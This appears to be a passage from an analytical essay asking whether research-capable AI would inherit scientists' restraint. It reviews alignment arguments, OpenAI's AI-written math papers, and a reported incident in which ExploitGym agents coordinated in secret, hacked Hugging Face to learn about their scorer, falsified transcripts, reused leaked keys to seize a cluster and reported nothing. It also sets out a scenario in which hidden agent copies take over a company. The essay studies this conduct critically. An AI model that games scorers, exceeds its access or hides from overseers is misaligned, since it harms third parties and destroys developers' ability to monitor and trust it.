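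Karnofsky answered that this was like worrying that humanity's values will change over many more generations. He thought a misaligned AI would probably diverge in a worse way than future humans would. The comparison is imperfect, because over a century of ordinary history people die, argue with their children and meet rivals who think they are wrong. A fast Alice who spent a century alone would have nobody at her own speed to correct her, unless the developers also ran other people at that speed. Running many copies of Alice would help less, because they would start with the same blind spots.

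Ordinary life also limits how far a decent person's mistakes can go. Someone who becomes convinced of a mad theory is usually held back by a boss, a spouse or a lack of money. The example of the sped-up Alice shows that an AI that faithfully imitated a scientist would have the scientist's values, but not the conditions in which those values have so far produced good behaviour.

### Alien drives and safe motives

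In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers grow modern AI more than they design it, and that its motives will be a complicated mix of strange drives. They expect at least one of these drives to be open-ended, so that the AI could always satisfy it slightly better with more matter and energy. On this view, training on human writing would not give an AI human motives, and the AI would stop behaving well once it had better options.

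Carlsmith, who reviewed the argument in November 2025 shortly before starting a job at Anthropic, accepted that AI motives may well be strange but denied that this dooms everyone. By human-like motives he means motives built from human concepts. An AI that wanted to fill the universe with paperclips would have a human-like motive if it meant the same thing by "paperclip" as we do. He was not asking, as Byrnes was, whether an AI would feel shame or friendship.

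Carlsmith thinks training on text makes human concepts likely to play some part in an AI's motives. Like Ngo, he stresses that an AI, unlike our ancestors, has a concept of what its makers want from it. A language model needs to understand honesty and helpfulness early on, and he thinks this raises the chance that such concepts shape its motives. He also argues that people who treat a chatbot's outburst as evidence that alignment is hard should treat the rarity of such outbursts as some evidence that it is not so hard.

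Carlsmith's larger point is that small errors in an AI's values might be disastrous if it optimised the whole future according to them, but developers could instead try to build AI that follows instructions and rejects certain kinds of action. An agent with a rule against lying, for example, refuses to lie now even if its honesty will lead it to tell five lies later. He thinks such rules tolerate more error, because the agent uses them to rule out actions rather than to search for the action that best satisfies them.

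He illustrates this with an invented concept, "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some unusual cases. An AI that cared about schmonesty would be a little alien. But two honest people also disagree about odd cases, and nobody infers that one of them will cheat whenever circumstances are new. Similarly, an image classifier can make mistakes that no human would and still recognise nearly every cat. The differences matter if they show up in the dangerous situations that the AI meets.

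Ordinary human refusal is similar. Most people who would not release a plague reject the act as soon as they understand what it is, without working out its long-run consequences. If Carlsmith is right, an AI could have that part of a scientist's character without the rest, so it would not need to copy all of Alice's.

Carlsmith lists two main difficulties. First, an AI with long-term goals will look for a route that its rules do not forbid. If it will not lie, for example, it may find a way to take control without lying. Second, the rules must have the right weight. If they have too little, a large enough prize outweighs them, and if they have too much, the AI becomes too nervous to be useful. He notes that the first difficulty would apply even to an AI with ideal human morals if it had enough routes to power, so it would also apply to a saintly scientist with the same options.

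Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligent AI would constantly face situations radically unlike its training because it would have more options. Carlsmith accepts that this could happen but thinks developers might avoid it. They could increase an AI's abilities only in settings where it had no dangerous options, then train and test it at its new level before trusting it with more options. He is most hopeful about AI of intermediate ability, which could help people solve the problem for its successors. Even so, he calls relying on strange and poorly understood drives "extremely scary" and says people should try very hard to avoid it.

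Carlsmith's case is more persuasive for AI that works under supervision and has few ways to do harm. Yudkowsky and Soares are more persuasive if companies give a system many routes to power at once, since a small gap in its rules would then be enough to let it take one. Arguments about how alien AI is can't settle the disagreement on their own, because the answer also depends on how far training carries over to situations that matter and how quickly developers give AI new options.

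### Characters from human writing

Dario Amodei, the CEO of the AI company Anthropic, argued that AI systems inherit human motives. In January 2026 he published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the dangers of AI. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings.

Amodei objected to a hidden assumption in the standard pessimistic argument, that an AI must be "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". He said Anthropic's researchers had found models to be far more psychologically complex, with a wide range of humanlike motives, or "personas", inherited from their early training on human writing. If he is right, an AI that does research would draw on the many scientists, teachers and colleagues in its data, and training would already be doing something close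 to imitating somebody like Alice.

Yudkowsky objected that this misdescribed his side, since a paperclip maximiser is not "monomaniacally" focused on paperclips. His book with Soares argues that a huge mixture of preferences is no comfort if one of them is open-ended. In *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a LessWrong discussion of the essay, a participant defended Amodei and said he had not attacked a straw man. The blogger Zvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, found the essay good in many respects, especially for readers who know only the basics. It left him with a slightly better opinion of Anthropic, though he also had criticisms.

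Amodei's observation counts against the idea that training produces a mind with one simple goal, and slightly supports Karnofsky's plan, which depends on a model that can take on a recognisable person's character. But motives can conflict, and a person with many of them can still be ambitious. Having many motives restrains an AI only if some of them weigh strongly against doing harm.

Human writing also contains characters other than Alice. A model trained on every biography of a scientist has also been trained on accounts of Stalin and Lysenko, and on many fictional villains. Carlsmith says that some of the misconduct recorded in current models seems to come from the model shifting between recognisable human characters. An engineer would want to know which character the model falls back on when its work becomes strange. Human writing helps least with those cases, because no author has described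 from experience what a decent person does after finding a reliable way to conquer the world.

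## How AI systems that do research behave

When LeCun compared AI with Einstein in 2023, AI systems had done little research. By October 2026 they had written hundreds of mathematics papers and were doing much of the daily work in at least one leading AI laboratory. Outside investigators had also studied a serious breach by AI agents in detail. People can therefore begin to use real systems to check premise 4, that AI of comparable research ability would resemble scientists in the relevant respects.

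### What the systems have achieved

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The manuscripts fall into 372 families of related results and include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is for a computer to find even approximate solutions to certain puzzles. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

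If each family answers one problem, the model produced a publishable result for about one problem in eleven. If it also spent three hours on each failure, OpenAI used about 12,000 hours of computing, or 32 hours per family. That is still very little computing time for an open research problem, even if many of the results turn out to be minor.

OpenAI chose what to publish, and outsiders have had little time to check it. An independent panel of mathematicians advised the company on the release but has not endorsed the findings. The day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). About 42% of the main results come with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. This check doesn't require trusting OpenAI,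 but it can't show that a theorem is new or worth proving. Most results came from one fixed procedure, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, though the exceptions include some of the most prominent. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes ten results on long-standing problems, but this too is the company's own account.

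If even a modest share of the proofs turn out to be correct, the model can do mathematical research. But OpenAI posed the problems, and success is easier to check in mathematics than in any other field. Research on AI is a harder test because a computer can't check whether a question was worth asking.

In September 2026 OpenAI claimed to have built an automated "research intern". Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) points out that this figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

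People still set the agents' priorities and judged their results. Over the previous six months, more than half of the agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. The figures are OpenAI's own, and an AI classifier decided which tasks had succeeded. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned at the same time that faster progress was creating new dangers. He called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. His warning makes the figures harder to dismiss as advertising, though a company can also promote its products by calling them dangerous.

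The best outside evidence shows weaker results. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of model credit, further credit for experiments and full access to the web. The researchers who had written the original papers graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. They gave overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both.

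The agents did all the engineering without help, and their first ideas were close to the researchers' own. They dismissed these ideas after testing them on small or artificial datasets, and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. AI reviewers criticised the drafts over dozens of rounds without accepting one, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They ignored explicit instructions about paper length and how long to spend exploring. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model failed in nearly all the same ways.

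Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. But blind peer review, the usual alternative, is noisy. Kirgis and colleagues note that when NeurIPS had the same papers judged by two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and report only the accepted ones.

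Agents do better when a computer can score the result. Kirgis and colleagues list several projects in which agents beat human experts at improving a fixed measure, such as how fast a small language model trains. In another project, parallel agents improved a method for training a stronger model using a weaker one to supervise it, which researchers use as a stand-in for people supervising AI smarter than themselves. None of this is transformative research, which would require a system to carry a large project through years of decisions that nobody can score. The behavior of current systems is therefore evidence about AI that works as an assistant or a narrow specialist, and only indirect evidence about AI that could cure cancer.

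### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether an AI can break into software through one specified weakness. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, OpenAI discovered this only on 19 July, after agents in a separate evaluation had used access keys left behind by the first group to take control of one of OpenAI's computing clusters.

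The agents organised their work much like a research project, although they were breaking into software rather than doing science. They divided up problems, ran experiments, circulated reports and checked one another's results. Nobody had given them a method for finding what they were looking for, so they are a reasonable, though imperfect, test of how capable problem-solvers behave when a project goes badly.

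Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, spent six days at OpenAI studying what had happened. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which measures what AI agents can do, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They had more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. About 95% of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI called "highly-persistent". The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

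The benchmark's makers estimate that they unintentionally made 30% to 40% of its targets impossible to break in the specified way. Agents given impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat. Within hours of starting to talk to one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. But they believed that the automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had found the answer by a forbidden method. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the agents could have handed in the answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to try to learn how the scorer worked.

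An AI classifier sorted the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. Most had several:

| Apparent reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
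| Resetting the software they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Many agents also risked their own tasks for the group. Some ran experiments that could end their run so that others might learn something about the scorer. When one agent hesitated, others urged it to go ahead, and it concluded that its own chances were already close to zero. Other agents refused to take such risks. One abandoned an experiment it had devised after estimating that the experiment had less than a 5% chance of helping and perhaps more than a 20% chance of ruining its own task.

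The agents knew that OpenAI had not authorised the attack. Wijk and colleagues found no case in which an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of its task, and some agents asked themselves whether it was ethical. One agent that continued gave its reasons as "task impossible, peers doing it". Another refused to take part. A third suggested to the group that it email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but dropped the idea when another agent vetoed it as manipulation of a real person. The agents' scruples mostly limited the methods they used and seldom kept them out of the attack.

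Investigators cannot be sure of the motives they infer from an AI's written reasoning, since its stated reasons may not be what drives its behaviour. Wijk and colleagues also had far too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, though the same model had been involved in the attack. It made mistakes, tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and in one case passed over a plainly deceptive message from an attacking agent. The investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although the investigators stand by their conclusions. In a LessWrong discussion, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, one reader blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and wanted outsiders to have the kind of access that transport accident investigators have.

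### Ambition, zeal or cheating

When the agents took over another company's servers, they were seeking power in the sense used here, because nobody had granted them that control. But they used control as a means to an end, as Russell's coffee-fetching robot does when it disables a human. The list of motives does not include ruling people or surviving. LeCun could fairly say that the agents showed no drive to dominate, but his critics had argued that an AI could be dangerous without one.

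The agents could not have disempowered humanity, but they met the other two conditions in Karnofsky and Soares's test for a dangerous AI. They pursued convergent instrumental subgoals, and they took actions that any overseer would at once have called unintended and harmful. Karnofsky and Soares think human researchers are very good at avoiding such actions, so the agents lacked the trait that is supposed to make scientists safe.

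AI agents do not always take all the resources they can. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiments could have used more resources, since their papers did not meet their own standard, yet they finished with hours left and more than half of their credit for using the model unspent. GPT-5.6 Sol did poor research in that study and joined the attack in the other study, so the model cannot be the only reason for the difference. In ExploitGym, the agents had a definite score to pursue and many others urging them on.

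One reader of Cotra's personal account of the investigation doubted that "rogue agency" was the right description, since the system may just have been "trying very hard to complete the task". This explanation fits most of the evidence, but it is less comforting than it sounds. Barnett and Gillen argued that a system that reliably overcomes obstacles will find methods nobody foresaw, and in this case the obstacles included other people's property rights.

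An agent with an impossible task would have failed anyway by carrying on honestly, so it lost nothing by trying to cheat and failing. Under the decision rule given earlier, only its inhibition, *I*, could hold it back. If passing is worth 1 and failing 0, cheating becomes worthwhile when its chance of success reaches *I*. If an agent thought the attack had a 5% chance of helping it pass, only an inhibition greater than 0.05, a twentieth of the value of passing, would have stopped it.

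By that calculation, most of the agents were barely unwilling to break into a company's computers. The calculation doesn't account for agents that helped others to their own detriment, or for the few that may have treated messages from other agents as instructions. One OpenAI researcher noted that the company had trained agents to work together in certain cases. Agents that obeyed such messages would be more like the Aum chemists than like an ambitious rebel, though the company they broke into would be harmed either way.

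The incident also has features of research misconduct. Like a scientist who invents data, the agents looked for ways to make a dishonest result appear honest. At least a fifth of them expressed a clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained some falsified entries. The falsifications that the investigators found were small tests that seemed to be aimed at an automated scorer, and the agents rarely reasoned about hiding things from people. The 7% is hard to compare with the similar share of Dutch researchers who admitted faking data, because the transcripts came only from agents that had found the message board.

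People who cheat mostly act alone and in secret, whereas the agents recruited openly. Of the 533 message-writing agents already active when the attack began, over 90% soon joined it, as one would expect if copies of a model share the same dispositions. However, the 1,200 agents that exchanged messages were at most about 6% of those OpenAI had launched, and nobody knows what the rest would have done if they had found the others.

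None of the agents reported the misconduct to a human. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six in which an agent considered doing so. Some of these agents thought that reporting was not their job, and others saw no way to do it and did not look for one. Human fraud often goes unreported too, but the profession depends on the occasional person who speaks up, such as the young researchers who exposed Stapel. Developers could test how much of the agents' silence comes from their circumstances by giving them an easy way to report misconduct and seeing how many use it.

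The breach was not an isolated case. METR has recorded 44 cases of agents doing things their users did not want, escaping from a testing setup or inventing results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A rate can't be calculated because nobody has published how many tasks agents completed without trouble. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI said its agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May, two months before the attack, so ExploitGym alone cannot explain this behaviour.

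### What the disputants expected

In 2021, Ngo hoped for AI that understood science well but had little agency. He expected that a system trained to prove theorems could far exceed human ability without having goals about the outside world. The OpenAI manuscripts partly fulfil this expectation, since they seem to come from a model that solves hard problems a few hours at a time. But nobody outside OpenAI has studied how that model behaves when it has other tools, and it is apparently a general system rather than the mathematics specialist Ngo had in mind.

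Ngo and Yudkowsky agreed in 2021 that GPT-3 was not very agentic, but Ngo thought it could reason, while Yudkowsky saw it as a mass of memorised shallow patterns. Companies have since used reinforcement learning to train models to complete long tasks with tools, because agents that do this are useful. Ngo's optimism depended on language models being able to reason without such training. They did learn some reasoning from text alone, but the systems that now do research have had a great deal of reinforcement learning, so his optimism applies least to them.

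In *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* (2023), Karnofsky gave a more exact list of results that should move Soares towards Karnofsky's view. AI systems would have to do really useful alignment research, meaning research on making AI pursue the goals people intend. Some combination of three other conditions would also have to hold: developers had trained the systems by methods much like those of 2023, some of the systems still seemed silly in many ways or showed no sign of reflecting on their goals, and humanity was still here.

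His minimum standard for "really useful" was that an AI, or a small group of AIs, should be the top contributor to a paper about as impressive as one at the 20th percentile of a list he gave. The list included a Redwood Research paper that traced how a small language model works out which name should come next in a sentence. Producing many such papers would not be enough if they seemed to come from some weird trick, because he wanted evidence that the AI could wrestle with the problem.

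| Karnofsky's observation | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Humanity is still here | Has occurred |
| Some capable AI systems still seem silly in important ways | Has occurred, as the rejected papers show |
| Training methods resemble those of 2023 | Disputable, since developers now use far more training by reward |
| AI is the top contributor to a strong alignment paper | Not clearly |

The last row matters most. The agents that improved weak-to-strong training did a kind of alignment work, but they were raising a fixed score, whereas Karnofsky was asking for work that goes beyond the current frontier. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study were not limited to a fixed score, and they failed. Their failures look rather like the harmless outcome Soares had described, in which a model makes moves that resemble a researcher's without getting closer to an answer. The agents judged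 poorly what was worth publishing and did not turn back from dead ends, so they fell short in the skills that Wentworth and Soares thought research needed most.

Karnofsky also said he should move towards Soares's view if there were a noticeable lack of strong AI-led alignment papers even though AI was making great strides, research teams used it heavily, and it was quite often the lead author of work as interesting as an average paper in *Science* or *Nature*. The condition about heavy use has certainly been met, at least at OpenAI. If a good share of the mathematics holds up, the condition about lead authorship will have been met too, and a continued shortage of good alignment papers would then count against Karnofsky's view. That would take at least some months to become clear, since OpenAI released the manuscripts only on 6 October.

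Soares had warned that the signal might never be clear. He thought many people put their hope in alignment work that was obviously hopeless, so he and Karnofsky might disagree about whether an AI-written paper was any good. Karnofsky accepted that this could happen, and said that both of them might then take the same events as support for their own views.

Karnofsky's list covers only the half of the disagreement about how much reflection and ambition research requires. The other half is whether training can make an AI reliably avoid obviously dangerous actions. Karnofsky could not name comparable observations about that, because Soares expects such training to fail in exotic situations, such as when the AI has just found a dependable way to conquer the world.

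### Conduct without real power

The Hugging Face agents were never close to such a situation. They failed in an ordinary one, with a test score at stake, and their failure is more informative than good behaviour would have been. An AI that attacks a company for a small advantage has shown that its restraint is unreliable, at least under that kind of pressure, but not that it would kill people for a larger advantage. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether the agents would have done more severe harm in other circumstances.

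Cotra (2026), speaking only for herself in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, nevertheless took the breach as a serious warning. In typical incidents six months earlier, single agents had edited the tests they had to pass or looked up answers they were not supposed to see. Compared with those, she thought, the July incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She argues that another jump of the same size in scale, cooperation and deceptiveness could lead agents to try hard to keep hidden copies of themselves running inside an AI company, which she expects them to be capable of within about six months. The hidden copies could then win over later, stronger models and gradually take control of the company's work.

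Each step in this sequence is possible, but Cotra is extrapolating from a few incidents, and the agents would need longer-term aims as well as greater abilities. The July agents were trying to get a high score, and most of them stopped when their runs ended. Redwood Research argues more narrowly that unauthorised cooperation among today's AI systems could make a later takeover easier even if those systems remain mostly short-sighted, for example by leaving security systems compromised or by passing bad habits on to future models. Some of this has already happened on a small scale, when a second group of agents used the keys that the first had left behind.

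OpenAI's response to the breach makes future evidence harder to interpret. The company paused some of its reinforcement learning, hardened its test environments, expanded its monitoring and required stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. If a later model leaves other companies alone, it might have become more scrupulous or might have learned which actions its overseers notice, and its behaviour in the laboratory could look the same in both cases.

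Researchers could learn more about a misbehaving model by running it in many other situations and examining its training data. METR has asked for outside experts to get this access after serious incidents. In this case, Wijk and colleagues could not question the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.
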